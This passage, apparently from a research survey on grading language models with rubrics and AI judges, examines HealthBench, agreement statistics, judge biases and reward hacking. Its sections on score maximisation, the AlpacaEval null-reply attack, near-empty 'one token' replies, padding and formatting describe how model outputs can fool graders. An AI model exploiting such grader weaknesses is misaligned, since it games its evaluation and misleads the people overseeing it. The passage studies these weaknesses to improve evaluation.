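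The fever rubric is hackable under the first definition but not the second. A model that starts by giving the three replies equally often has an average score of 0.33 and an average quality of 0.50. Maximising the score leads it to give the best reply every time, so the rubric is not hackable under the second definition. But if training stopped when the model gave the first reply 40% of the time and the third 60% of the time, its average score would have risen to 0.40 while its average quality fell to 0.40.

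### Rewards for guessing

Some imperfect scores reward bad behaviour even when the grader makes no mistakes. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) studied tests that award 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". On these tests, a model with any chance of being right scores more on average by guessing. The researchers argue that this is one reason models still state falsehoods confidently. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth, WildBench, used a rubric that could still give an honest "I don't know" a lower score than a fair answer containing a fabrication.

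Their remedy is to subtract $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer and to state the rule in the question. If $p$ is the model's chance of being right, answering earns on average

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

This is above zero only when $p$ is greater than $t$. At $t = 0.75$, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints this as 2.) A model that is 60% sure would average 0.6 − 0.4 × 3, or −0.6, by answering, so it should say "I don't know" and take zero. At 80% it would average 0.2 and should answer. An equivalent rule deducts nothing for mistakes but gives 0.75 points for "I don't know", which is more than the 0.6 a 60% guess would average.

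The same calculation applies to a single rubric item. Suppose the correct dose of paracetamol earns 8 points. If a wrong dose loses no points, a model should always guess. If a wrong dose loses 24 points, the model should give one only when its confidence is above 75%.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the work by Kalai and colleagues, argues that better models will not make the problem disappear, because some questions are unanswerable and so no model will reach 100% accuracy. A harder problem is that some mistakes are more serious than others, and Kalai and colleagues concede that their three outcomes ignore this. They also concede that people express uncertainty by hedging, leaving out details or asking questions. A reply that asks the baby's age, for example, is neither a wrong answer nor an "I don't know".

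A penalty also gives a model a reason to abstain, but not the ability to judge when to do so. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain* (2026) makes this point about a rescaled version of the rule. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), four leading models answered factual questions with the rule stated in the prompt. They abstained more often as the threshold rose. But when they lost 3 or 9 points for each mistake, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering.

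*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) found an even weaker response to the threshold in 12 versions of smaller open models. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line to the prompt that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points. The models barely responded to the threshold even when the prompt gave them the probability that their answer was right.

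These experiments put the rule in a prompt, so they don't refute the claim that training on a different score would change behaviour. Moon also trained one model on examples with four different thresholds. The model answered less often as the threshold rose, but it still failed a test of whether it followed the rule. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that poorly designed rewards for stating confidence made models less accurate than models trained for accuracy alone, mainly on harder questions.

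### Rewards for the measured part of a job

The economics paper *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies workers with several duties, only some of which an employer can measure. Its main example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills on the test.

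Suppose a teacher on a fixed salary will happily work eight hours a day and divide them as the school asks. The value of a day is the hours spent teaching basic skills multiplied by the hours spent teaching creative thinking, so four hours of each gives 16. If the school pays a bonus for test scores, an hour teaching basic skills earns the teacher more than an hour teaching creative thinking. The teacher may work ten hours instead of eight, but will spend all ten on basic skills, so the day's value is zero.

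Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that a fixed wage can be best in such a case, even if good measures of the other task exist and the worker doesn't mind risk. The proof assumes that effort moves freely between tasks, that the unmeasured task is essential and that people will do some work without a bonus. When the tasks compete less directly and the worker is indifferent to risk, the best bonus rate for the measured task is

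$$\alpha_1 = B_1 - B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}$$

Here $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the values of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. $C_{12}$ is how much harder extra work on one task makes further work on the other, and $C_{22}$ is how quickly the unmeasured task becomes harder as the worker does more of it. If $B_1$ is 1, $B_2$ is 2 and the ratio $C_{12}/C_{22}$ is 0.5, the best bonus is zero. If working on one task makes the other easier, $C_{12}$ is negative and the bonus should be larger than $B_1$.

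An employer can also split the job. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend giving the easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and the remaining tasks to another.

The model applies more directly to employees, including those at AI companies, than to language models. A rubric rewards some parts of a good reply and omits others, but a language model doesn't have a fixed number of working hours to divide between them. If replies have a length limit, advice about thermometers takes space from advice about when to call 111. Without a limit, a reply can include both, but the parent then has to find the urgent sentence in a longer text. Training on measured skills may also improve unmeasured ones. For example, practice in spotting emergencies may help with cases that no rubric covers. Whether the tasks compete therefore needs to be tested for each language model and rubric.

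### How large the loss is and when it begins

None of these results is enough to predict how much quality will be lost by maximising a particular grader's score, because the loss depends on quantities that developers rarely know. The most important is how the grader errs on answers that are rare now but could become common in training. Suppose a judge badly overrates one kind of reply, which a model writes once in 100,000 attempts. A sample of 16,000 replies, the number Kwa and colleagues drew from a chat model, would have an 85% chance of containing none of that kind. A training run that scored 154,000 replies, like those in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, would have a 79% chance of including at least one, even if the model kept writing them at the same rate.

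The results also don't show when quality will start to fall. Skalse and colleagues illustrate a typical case in which true reward rises with the proxy for a while, then collapses as the proxy keeps climbing. During the rise, a developer would have good reason to trust the score. Their theorem shows that a reversal is possible somewhere among the policies, but not whether or when training will reach it. To find the turning point, a developer has to measure quality separately while the score is still rising.

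## How often graders agree with experts

Researchers usually defend a judge with an agreement study, in which experts and the judge grade the same answers and the researchers compare the verdicts. If at least two experts grade each answer separately, the researchers can also check whether the judge agrees with the experts as much as the experts agree with each other.

An agreement study can detect grader error but not an incomplete standard, because the experts and the grader apply the same standard. Perfect agreement on the fever rubric would not reveal that it omits ibuprofen.

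Human raters and the judge also need to do the same task. Chehbouni and colleagues looked at three studies that tested judges on SummEval, a collection of summaries with human ratings. The original raters had compared five summaries at a time and scored each from 1 to 5 for fluency, defined as well-written, grammatical sentences. One study gave its judge a different definition and a scale of 1 to 3, and another gave no definition. So even a high correlation with the human ratings would not show what the judge had measured.

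### Three measures of agreement

Raw agreement is the share of verdicts on which the judge and the expert match. It makes a judge look better than it is when most criteria are met. In HealthBench's data, 77% of the physicians' verdicts were "met". On 100 such verdicts, a hypothetical judge that always answered "met" would agree with the physicians 77 times. A judge that read the replies and matched the physicians on 63 of the 77 "met" verdicts and 14 of the 23 "not met" verdicts would also agree 77 times.

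| | Always says "met" | Reads the replies |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 77% | 77% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.40 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.44 | 0.70 |

Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the raw agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if both graders kept their overall rates of "met" but assigned the verdicts at random. The second judge gives 72 verdicts of "met", so $p_e$ is 0.77 × 0.72 + 0.23 × 0.28, or 0.62. Its kappa is (0.77 − 0.62) ÷ (1 − 0.62), or 0.40.

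Macro-F1 weights both verdicts equally, however rare one is. For each verdict, F1 is twice the number of times the expert and the judge both gave it, divided by the expert's count plus the judge's count. The second judge scores 2 × 63 ÷ (77 + 72), or 0.85, for "met" and 2 × 14 ÷ (23 + 28), or 0.55, for "not met", which average 0.70. The judge that always gives "met" scores 0.87 and 0, which average 0.44.

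A judge that said "met" at random 77% of the time would have a kappa of about 0 but a macro-F1 of about 0.50, so a macro-F1 of 0.70 is less than halfway from guessing to perfect agreement.

### HealthBench's judge and its physicians

OpenAI reported a macro-F1 of 0.709 for GPT-4.1, HealthBench's judge, measured against physicians' grades. In *Does the Citation Matter?* (October 2026), Agnoli, Barna and colleagues repeated the comparison on 3,000 of the physician-graded examples before using the judge to grade Google's AI search summaries. They got 0.707 for the judge and 0.681 for physicians compared with one another. This reproduces OpenAI's result, but the examples came from the same dataset, so it adds no evidence about other kinds of reply or criterion.

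Agreeing with physicians as well as they agree with each other is a modest achievement if they often disagree. Borgohain and Mariathas analyzed all 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, where a case is one reply paired with one criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Two people who each say "met" 77% of the time would agree on about 65% of cases by chance, so the physicians' 77.5% agreement gives a kappa of only about 0.36.

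Borgohain and Mariathas then estimated how much of the variance in the verdicts came from the physician and how much from the criterion:

| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Physician | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 15.8% |
| Left over | 81.8% |

The small share for physicians means that few were consistently strict or lenient. Removing the votes of seven outliers lowered the dispute rate by 0.06 percentage points. The criterion matters more because some criteria are easier to meet than others, but it accounts for only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variance in whether physicians disagree, depending on the method.

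The remaining 81.8% includes both disagreement between physicians and real differences between replies, since a good reply meets criteria that a bad one fails. Judging by the dispute rate, roughly 60 of the 82 points come from physicians giving different verdicts on the same case, and about 22 from differences between cases.

Borgohain and Mariathas tried to predict the disputes from the physicians' specialties, the wording of the criteria, the length of the replies and other features. None helped much. The clearest pattern appeared in 8,526 cases for which physicians had separately recorded what kind of uncertainty the conversation contained:

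| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Disputed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Genuine medical ambiguity only | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or unclear wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Missing context or unclear wording multiplied the odds of a dispute by 2.55, while genuine medical ambiguity had no detectable effect (an odds ratio of 1.01). This is probably because physicians can agree that a reply should admit medical uncertainty, but fill in missing facts differently. For example, one physician who reads "My baby has a fever" may picture a six-week-old and another a ten-month-old, so they disagree about how urgent the advice should be.

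Supplying the missing facts would probably reduce disputes, but not by much, because these categories explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. It would also make the test less useful, since a good reply should, among other things, notice that the baby's age is missing.

Some disputes may arise because the same physician would grade a case differently a second time. HealthBench can't be used to check this, because no physician graded the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists re-read breast biopsies with abnormal cells and repeated their earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time.

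### Is human agreement a ceiling?

Borgohain and Mariathas argue that GPT-4.1's score of 0.709 reflects a limit on how high any grader can score when the physicians themselves disagree. Whether this argument is right depends on why the physicians disagree.

HealthBench's physicians match each other 77.5% of the time, but how often a judge could match an individual physician depends on why they disagree. If all the disputes come from toss-up cases, on which physicians as a group would split evenly, no judge could exceed 77.5%. But the disputes could also arise if every case has a clear majority view and each physician departs from it 13% of the time through oversight or haste. Two physicians would still disagree on about 22.5% of cases, but a judge that always gave the majority view would match an individual 87% of the time. HealthBench has only two graders for 94% of its cases, too few to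 tell these possibilities apart.

Studies that settle physicians' disagreements give a better idea of what a judge can achieve. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 HealthBench conversations to Japanese healthcare. Two physicians graded each reply, and a group centred on the physician researchers resolved their disagreements. The two physicians agreed on 75.6% of 911 items, with a kappa of 0.51. Raw agreement was slightly lower than in HealthBench, but kappa was higher because chance alone would have produced agreement on only about half of the items.

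On a balanced form of F1, nine judges scored between 0.795 and 0.851 against the settled verdicts, while the physicians scored 0.756 against each other. The physicians' lower score doesn't show that the judges graded better, because it reflects the mistakes of both physicians being compared. If each physician were about as accurate as the best judge, independently matching the settled verdict 86% of the time, two physicians would agree with each other on only about 76% of items.

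Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*. They tested a judge against the majority of three physicians on 1,296 verdicts, and each physician against the other two. When those two disagreed, a fourth physician broke the tie.

| | Judge | Average physician |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 94.5% | 92.3% |
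| Cohen's kappa | 0.861 | 0.810 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.930 | 0.904 |

So an individual physician's performance is a useful benchmark for a judge, but not an upper limit. A judge can match physicians' shared view at least as consistently as a single physician does, though that view can still be wrong.

The physicians in this study agreed far more often than those in HealthBench. This may be partly because the study's rubrics split each expected answer into small, separate claims and linked the medical ones to passages in the source evidence. Even so, the judge's kappa fell to 0.697 on criteria about applying evidence to a patient, where individual physicians' kappas ranged from 0.48 to 0.69.

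Agreement also depends on the number of possible grades. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (Deng, Farber and colleagues, 2026), one model graded school pupils' science answers. When the model chose between "correct" and "incorrect", it matched the reference grades 76% of the time, with a kappa of 0.51. With five categories, agreement fell to 57% and kappa to 0.34.

They also ran the judge ten times on each answer and kept only the grades on which enough runs agreed. These grades were only slightly more accurate. Under the five-category scheme, raising the required level of agreement increased accuracy from 59.3% to 64.1% but cut the share of answers graded from 92.8% to 54%.

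### GDPval's automated grader

Patwardhan and colleagues found that GDPval's automated grader agreed with experts 65.7% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 70.8%. The researchers gave half credit when one grader called a tie and the other picked a winner, so a grader that tossed a coin would score 50%.

Both figures were higher for weaker models, whose work the graders could more easily tell from a professional's. If experts preferred a weak model's work in one comparison out of ten and never called a tie, a grader that always chose the professional's work would agree with them 90% of the time without comparing the two.

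The automated grader, which uses GPT-5, agreed with experts less often on work by capable OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to other evidence that models favour their own answers. If OpenAI used the grader to compare its newest models, it would be relying on the verdicts least likely to match an expert's.

### Replacing the judge

Developers retire models and release new ones, so a test that runs for years will probably change judges. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) examined how this affects verdicts by comparing four sizes of Qwen3, an open model, and four successive releases of MiniMax M2 on four sets of human-labelled answers.

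A larger or newer judge was usually no better than the one before it. Of 18 upgrades from one judge to the next, only two brought an improvement that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and both replaced the smallest Qwen3 model with the second smallest. On PandaLM, a set of general comparisons, the largest Qwen3 model scored 76.9% and the smallest 77.9%. No judge came first on all four sets.

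The gap between judges and people also depended on which answers they graded. On PandaLM, the best judge had a kappa of 0.753, compared with 0.920 for people. On a set of technical support answers, the best judge had a kappa of 0.620, compared with 0.562 for people.

Hisada and colleagues found no simple advantage for the best-known models either. Qwen3.8-27B, which is small enough for a research group to run itself, came first with its reasoning mode switched off, and GPT-6.1-Sol came last. When Hisada and colleagues replaced their main judge with Gemini 3.8 Flash, the two judges agreed on 86.0% of verdicts, with a kappa of 0.72. The main judge changed 7.3% of its verdicts when it regraded the same replies against the same criteria.

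Replacing the judge hardly changed the average difference between scores under translated and adapted rubrics (0.036 with one judge and 0.035 with the other). An average can stay stable while many individual verdicts change, because changes in opposite directions cancel. A developer who wants to compare old and new scores should still regrade the old answers with the new judge, since the changes may not cancel next time.

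Using several judges at once helps less than it would if their mistakes were independent. With independent mistakes, the majority of five judges who were each right 70% of the time would be right 84% of the time. But when Yang and colleagues took votes from repeated runs of one model, its mistakes were highly correlated. On LLMBar, a set of deliberately tricky comparisons, a formula that assumed independence mispredicted the accuracy of these votes by a median of 7.8 percentage points, while one that allowed for the correlation was off by 0.8. Panels of different models were also less accurate than they would have been if their mistakes were independent.

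### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

If developers know how often a judge makes each kind of mistake, they can correct its average score. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) does this with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect diagnostic tests. The formula uses the judge's sensitivity (the share of met criteria that it credits) and specificity (the share of unmet criteria that it rejects). Developers estimate both from a calibration set, a sample that experts have also graded.

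The judge's "met" verdicts consist of the met criteria it rightly credits and the unmet ones it wrongly credits:

$$\text{observed} = \text{true} \times \text{sensitivity} + (1 - \text{true}) \times (1 - \text{specificity})$$

Solving for the true rate gives

$$\text{true} = \frac{\text{observed} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80 marks a model as meeting 60% of the criteria, the true rate is (0.60 + 0.80 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.80 − 1), or about 0.57. Out of 100 criteria, the judge correctly credits about 51 of the 57 that the model meets and wrongly credits about 9 of the other 43.

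Without the correction, this judge makes models look more alike than they are. True rates of 0.30 and 0.90 become observed rates of 0.41 and 0.83.

Agnoli and colleagues used this kind of correction when they checked whether the web pages cited in Google's summaries supported the summaries' statements. Their classifier disagreed with people on 19 of 100 statements. In 16 of those, people found support that the classifier had missed, so its uncorrected support rate was probably too low. After the correction, they estimated that the cited pages supported 56.7% of statements.

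The correction still requires expert grading. If the sensitivity and specificity above were estimated from 100 met and 100 unmet criteria, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 0.50 to 0.64, even with unlimited verdicts from the judge. Experts could get almost the same precision without a judge by grading 200 randomly chosen criteria. When Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two models' replies, none was accurate enough to beat human grading with the same number of human labels. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough to do so on AlpacaEval, another set of comparisons.

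Developers save much more expert time if they calibrate a judge once and reuse that calibration for many models, but this works only if the judge's error rates are the same for each model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested that assumption on exam questions with known answers. The paper summarised each judge by Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge that guesses scores 0.

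On biology questions, Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 when it judged Qwen 2.5's answers but 0.09 when it judged Gemma 3's. J is the denominator of the correction formula, so a low J magnifies errors in the numerator. An error of 0.02 there shifts the corrected rate by about 0.03 when J is 0.7, and by 0.20 when J is 0.1. In one of Fiedler's biology comparisons, a shared calibration ranked the wrong model higher, with a confidence interval that seemed to rule out the right answer. Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each model before trusting a shared calibration.

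The formula also fails when a judge that looks for faults reports none. *Catching One in Five*, a 2026 study of AI agents that handle transactions, describes such a case. The judge caught only about a fifth of the kinds of fault that people found, so it could report none whether faults were absent or common, and only human checks could show which was true.

### Answers optimised for the judge

Training a model against a judge can also change the judge's error rates. Suppose a developer trains the model in the earlier example until the judge's specificity falls from 0.80 to 0.60. Out of every 100 criteria, the model still meets 57, but the judge now wrongly credits 17 of the 43 unmet ones instead of 9. The observed rate rises from 0.60 to 0.69 even though the model has not improved.

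Reusing the old calibration would increase the error. With the original specificity of 0.80, the formula gives a true rate of 0.69, so the developer would report a gain of 0.12 instead of the 0.09 in the raw scores. With the new specificity of 0.60, the formula correctly gives 0.57.

Specificity can fall like this without any change to the judge, because it depends on the mix of failing answers. Suppose the judge rejects 90% of replies that leave a point out entirely, but only 10% of replies that mention the right topic without making the required claim. If one failure in eight is of the second kind, specificity is 0.80. If training teaches the model to mention the topic, and that share rises to three in eight, specificity falls to 0.60.

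An agreement study on ordinary answers can't rule this out. Physicians graded replies from one existing commercial model in *JHealthBench-L* and from DeepSeek-V4-Pro in the study by Zhao and colleagues. Neither team had trained the model against its judge, so their figures are weak evidence of how well a judge would agree with physicians on answers from a model that has learned over thousands of attempts what the judge rewards.

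In the example, the judge's raw agreement with experts would fall from 86% to 77% during training. The developer would notice only by asking experts to grade new replies from the trained model. Even then, 77% might not seem worrying, because HealthBench's physicians agreed with each other about that often. Nearly all the new mistakes would be in the model's favour, which is a clearer warning, but a single agreement figure doesn't show this. Developers therefore need to measure sensitivity and specificity separately, and repeat this as training continues.

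## Experiments that change one feature of an answer or a rubric

Researchers can test a grader without asking experts to mark every answer. They change one feature of an answer and grade both versions. Because they made the change themselves, they know how it should affect the grade. If it doesn't affect quality, such as swapping the order of two answers in a comparison, the verdict should stay the same. If it makes the answer worse, such as multiplying a dose by a hundred, the score should fall.

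Such an experiment can also expose an incomplete standard, which an agreement study can't. If a researcher edits an answer so that it also recommends ibuprofen for a six-week-old and the score doesn't fall, the gap in the fever rubric becomes obvious.

### Essays written to fool a program

The method is older than language models. In *Stumping E-Rater* (2001), Powers, Burstein and colleagues invited writing experts to fool e-rater, a program that scored essays for the company behind the GRE, an American graduate school admissions test. The experts learned how the program worked, then wrote essays they expected it to score too high or too low. Two trained readers marked the same essays for comparison. The experts found it easier to get scores that were too high than too low. One essay that scored too high repeated the same paragraph 37 times.

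In 2014 Les Perelman, a former director of writing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and a group of students built a program that generated grammatical but meaningless essays from as many as three keywords. A commercial scoring program gave its essay on privacy 5.4 out of 6.

The scoring programs of that period relied on features that tend to accompany good writing, such as length and unusual vocabulary, and could not detect whether an essay made sense. Language models are far better at processing meaning, but surface features still affect the grades they give.

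### The order of the answers

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges from nine companies on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers that people had already compared. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, so a judge that ignored the order would choose the first answer about half the time. Claude Opus 4.6 was 0.4 percentage points from half, GPT-5.4 was 8.3, and Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, was 19.2. Qwen 3 8B was also the most consistent judge when the researchers repeated the grading, so a developer who checked only its reliability would have missed this bias.

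Verdicts that change in opposite directions can cancel out in this average. GPT-4o-mini's average was only 4.7 points from half, but it changed its verdict on 12.7% of pairs when the order of the answers changed. On JudgeBench, a harder set in which one answer is objectively correct, it changed its verdict on 38% of pairs.

The size of the effect depends on the task as well as the judge. Claude Haiku 4.5 was 4.1 points from half on MT-Bench. When it compared summaries of news articles for *BayesJudge* (2026), its verdict depended on the order in 908 pairs. It chose whichever summary came second in 794 of those pairs and whichever came first in one. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, notes that order matters most when the two answers are close in quality.

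A verdict that changes with the order of the two answers is weak evidence of which one is better. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) found that four judges were right about 47% to 51% of the time on JudgeBench pairs where the order changed their verdict. A figure near 50% is expected, since a judge that switches between a right and a wrong answer must be right in one order and wrong in the other. On pairs where their verdicts held steady, the judges were right only about 60% to 69% of the time. Grading in both orders therefore removes many verdicts that are no better than chance, but not all the wrong ones.

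*Tampered ML* (2026) suggests that order can also affect the verdicts of judges that understand the material. Its judges chose between a sound design for a machine-learning study and a copy with a planted flaw. Claude Opus 4.6, which showed hardly any order effect on MT-Bench, showed one of the most visible order effects here. When it chose the sound design in only one order, its explanation for that correct choice identified the planted flaw 92% of the time, according to a second model that checked.

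Letting a model reason at length before it answers may reduce order effects. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models that do this are almost unaffected by order, but it tested multiple-choice questions and searches through several documents rather than judging. Norman and colleagues switched extended reasoning off, so their figures may overstate order effects for judges that use it. A developer can avoid relying on either result by grading every pair in both orders, as in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, if twice as many grading calls is acceptable.

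### Length and formatting

Early judges had a reputation for rewarding long answers. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) recounts that GPT-4 favoured longer answers over shorter ones of similar quality, so researchers adjusted win rates for length on AlpacaEval, which compares a model's replies with those of a fixed reference model.

Recent measurements of judges' preference for length seem to conflict. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between the difference in length and the verdict, at most 0.011 for any of their 21 judges. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, found strong preferences for length in some of the same models. He padded answers to about 2.8 times their original length without improving them, and separately added chatbot-style headings and bullet points to plain prose. In the table, +1 means the judge always chose the altered version, −1 means it always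 chose the original, and 0 means it had no overall preference.

| Judge | Padded answer | Formatted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Different methods probably explain much of the conflict. The answers in MT-Bench differ in accuracy, relevance and much else besides length, so a weak correlation across them doesn't show how a judge would respond to padding. Soumik tested this better by changing the length and trying to keep the rest equal. But he had only 50 padded pairs, so the small negative figures could be due to chance. The models also date from 2024 and 2025.

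Judges are sometimes right to prefer the longer answer. When Soumik cut answers short, so that the longer version was more complete, all five judges chose the longer version at least 88% of the time. Formatting might also improve an answer by making it easier to read, so he asked two people to compare 30 of the formatted pairs. They preferred the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o preferred it 73% to 97% of the time. Two people and 30 pairs are too few to establish what readers prefer, but the gap is large.

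### Who wrote the answer

A judge that gives its own answers higher marks may be biased, or its answers may be better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) proposes comparing the judge's marks with trusted marks for the same answers and counting only the excess as bias.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tested whether judges prefer their own work when writing style plays no part. They gave ten models a list of 200 one-sentence story ideas and asked each to pick the 20 that would make the best story. The same models then marked all the selections on a seven-point scale without being told which model had made them. Kimi K2.6 gave its own selections 1.09 points more than other models' selections, and GPT-5.5 gave its own 0.86 more. But nearly every other judge also gave Kimi's selections high marks. When the researchers adjusted for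 the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and left out two judges that gave almost everything the same marks, the average preference for a judge's own selections fell to 0.003 points.

Telling the judges who had made a selection had a larger effect. Judges scored a selection about 0.4 points higher when the prompt described it as their own than when the prompt attributed it to another language model. All ten judges showed this effect, and it was the same whether the label was true or false.

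Chae and colleagues didn't test written answers, whose phrasing a judge might recognise or find familiar. Their result therefore doesn't rule out self-preference in a test such as GDPval, where the automated grader agreed with experts less often on work by capable OpenAI models. The result still gives developers a good reason to remove names from answers before grading, including names that a model writes into its own reply.

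Other remarks in the prompt can influence a judge too. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Models*, asked nine models to choose between pairs of answers after the user had stated a preference. The models matched the human labels between 24% and 58.5% of the time, while guessing would match half. No judge would match every label, because people disagree about such pairs, but 24% is well below chance, which suggests that the judge was following the user.

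### Answers with no content

In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024), Zheng, Pang and colleagues submitted the same text in reply to every question on AlpacaEval. They wrote the text to disrupt the judge's comparison, and it answered none of the questions. It still won 86.5% of the time after the adjustment for length. The judge was a 2023 version of GPT-4, so the figure doesn't describe current judges, but it shows that a reputable test could rank a useless entry near the top.

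Judges can accept nearly empty replies even when they have a correct reference answer for comparison. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave judges questions, correct reference answers and replies that contained almost nothing. GPT-4o accepted some of these replies as correct up to 35% of the time. Some large open models accepted them more than 60% of the time, while OpenAI's o1 and Claude 4 did so much less often. The rates varied widely with the reply and the set of questions. Asking the judge to reason step by step or taking a majority of several verdicts didn't reliably help. Leaving the question out of the prompt, so that the judge had only the two answers to compare, helped substantially.

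The team then retrained two smaller models as judges on 160,000 graded answers plus 20,000 answers with no real content, all of the latter marked wrong. The new judges accepted near-empty replies close to 0% of the time, including kinds of reply that weren't in the added examples. They didn't become too strict, since the smaller one agreed with human graders with a kappa of 0.90. This is strong evidence that developers can fix a known grader error with relatively little extra training data. It is weaker evidence about replies that exploit other mistakes, because all the near-empty replies in the test were of the same general type as those in the training.

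### Errors added to medical answers

Most of the experiments above test whether graders give credit that an answer doesn't deserve. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether graders fail to penalize errors. They started with replies from o3, an OpenAI model, to questions from three medical tests. A second model inserted one error into each reply and left the rest unchanged. It chose from 13 types of error but never saw the rubric, so it couldn't target or avoid the rubric's gaps. Each test's usual judge then graded both versions.

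Twelve reviewers, most of them doctors or medical students, checked 117 of the pairs, two per pair. In 80.3% of the reviews, the reviewer concluded that the error could change the diagnosis or the patient's care.

| Test | Original scored higher | Same score | Damaged version scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 31.1% | 57.7% | 11.2% |
| LiveMedBench | 16.1% | 76.6% | 7.3% |
| HealthBench Professional | 7.0% | 89.2% | 3.7% |

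An added error should never improve a medical answer, but the last column shows how often the answer with the error scored higher. Some of those cases are probably noise, because a judge can give different verdicts on the same text. If so, noise also explains some of the pairs in which the original scored higher, and the rubrics caught fewer errors than the first column suggests.

HealthBench Professional, a newer OpenAI test based on clinicians' conversations with chatbots, has about two criteria per question in this sample, compared with about 11 in HealthBench, so more of each answer goes unchecked.

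The results for HealthBench depended heavily on the type of error:

| Error added to the reply | Original scored higher | Same score | Damaged version scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises waiting when the patient needs care | 72.8% | 23.6% | 3.7% |
| Recommends the wrong treatment | 60.5% | 34.0% | 5.6% |
| Recommends a treatment that is unsafe for this patient | 56.7% | 38.7% | 4.6% |
| Urges emergency care without need | 46.6% | 41.8% | 11.6% |
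| Leaves out a critical step | 33.6% | 55.8% | 10.6% |
| Gives the wrong diagnosis | 31.3% | 56.0% | 12.7% |
| Applies a narrow finding too broadly | 20.3% | 69.7% | 9.9% |
| Gives the wrong dose | 19.9% | 68.5% | 11.6% |
| Adds an unsupported diagnosis | 19.0% | 66.8% | 14.2% |
| Cites invented evidence | 18.8% | 65.6% | 15.6% |
| Expresses too much certainty | 17.8% | 72.6% | 9.6% |
| Gives the wrong numerical threshold | 15.8% | 71.9% | 12.3% |

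The table leaves out failure to ask for information, which had only six pairs. For the last five types, the rubrics did no better than chance at separating the original from the damaged version. Two of these, wrong doses and wrong thresholds, were among the errors that the clinical reviewers most clearly agreed could affect care.

The pattern makes sense given how physicians write rubrics. A physician who writes a criterion for the fever message will probably think of urgency, so a reply that tells the parent of a feverish six-week-old to wait will lose points. The physician is much less likely to anticipate an invented study or a particular wrong dose of paracetamol. Better judges can't fully solve this problem. When Farrow and colleagues regraded a set of HealthBench pairs with two other judges, a tied score was still the most common result.

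Adding criteria for known types of error helped with some of them. On a sample of HealthBench pairs, the judge caught 90.6% of invented evidence and 61.8% of treatment errors with the new criteria. But it also flagged real studies as invented, especially those published after its training data ended.

The researchers also tried a fact-checker that splits an answer into claims and searches the web for each one. On 380 pairs with tied rubric scores, it flagged the inserted error about 78% of the time. It also flagged at least one claim in 55.3% of the original replies. Nobody had verified those replies, so some of the flags may have been correct. Still, a developer who checked every flag by hand would have to review more than half of the original replies.

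These percentages don't estimate how often real medical answers contain errors that graders miss, because the researchers chose which errors to insert and how many of each. A real model makes some kinds of mistake far more often than others.

### Defects in the rubric

Researchers can also keep the answer fixed and change the rubric. Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, began by looking for defects in three medical tests. They used RIFT, a classification of rubric defects from Snorkel AI, a company that supplies training data. It lists eight:

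| Defect | Applies to | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
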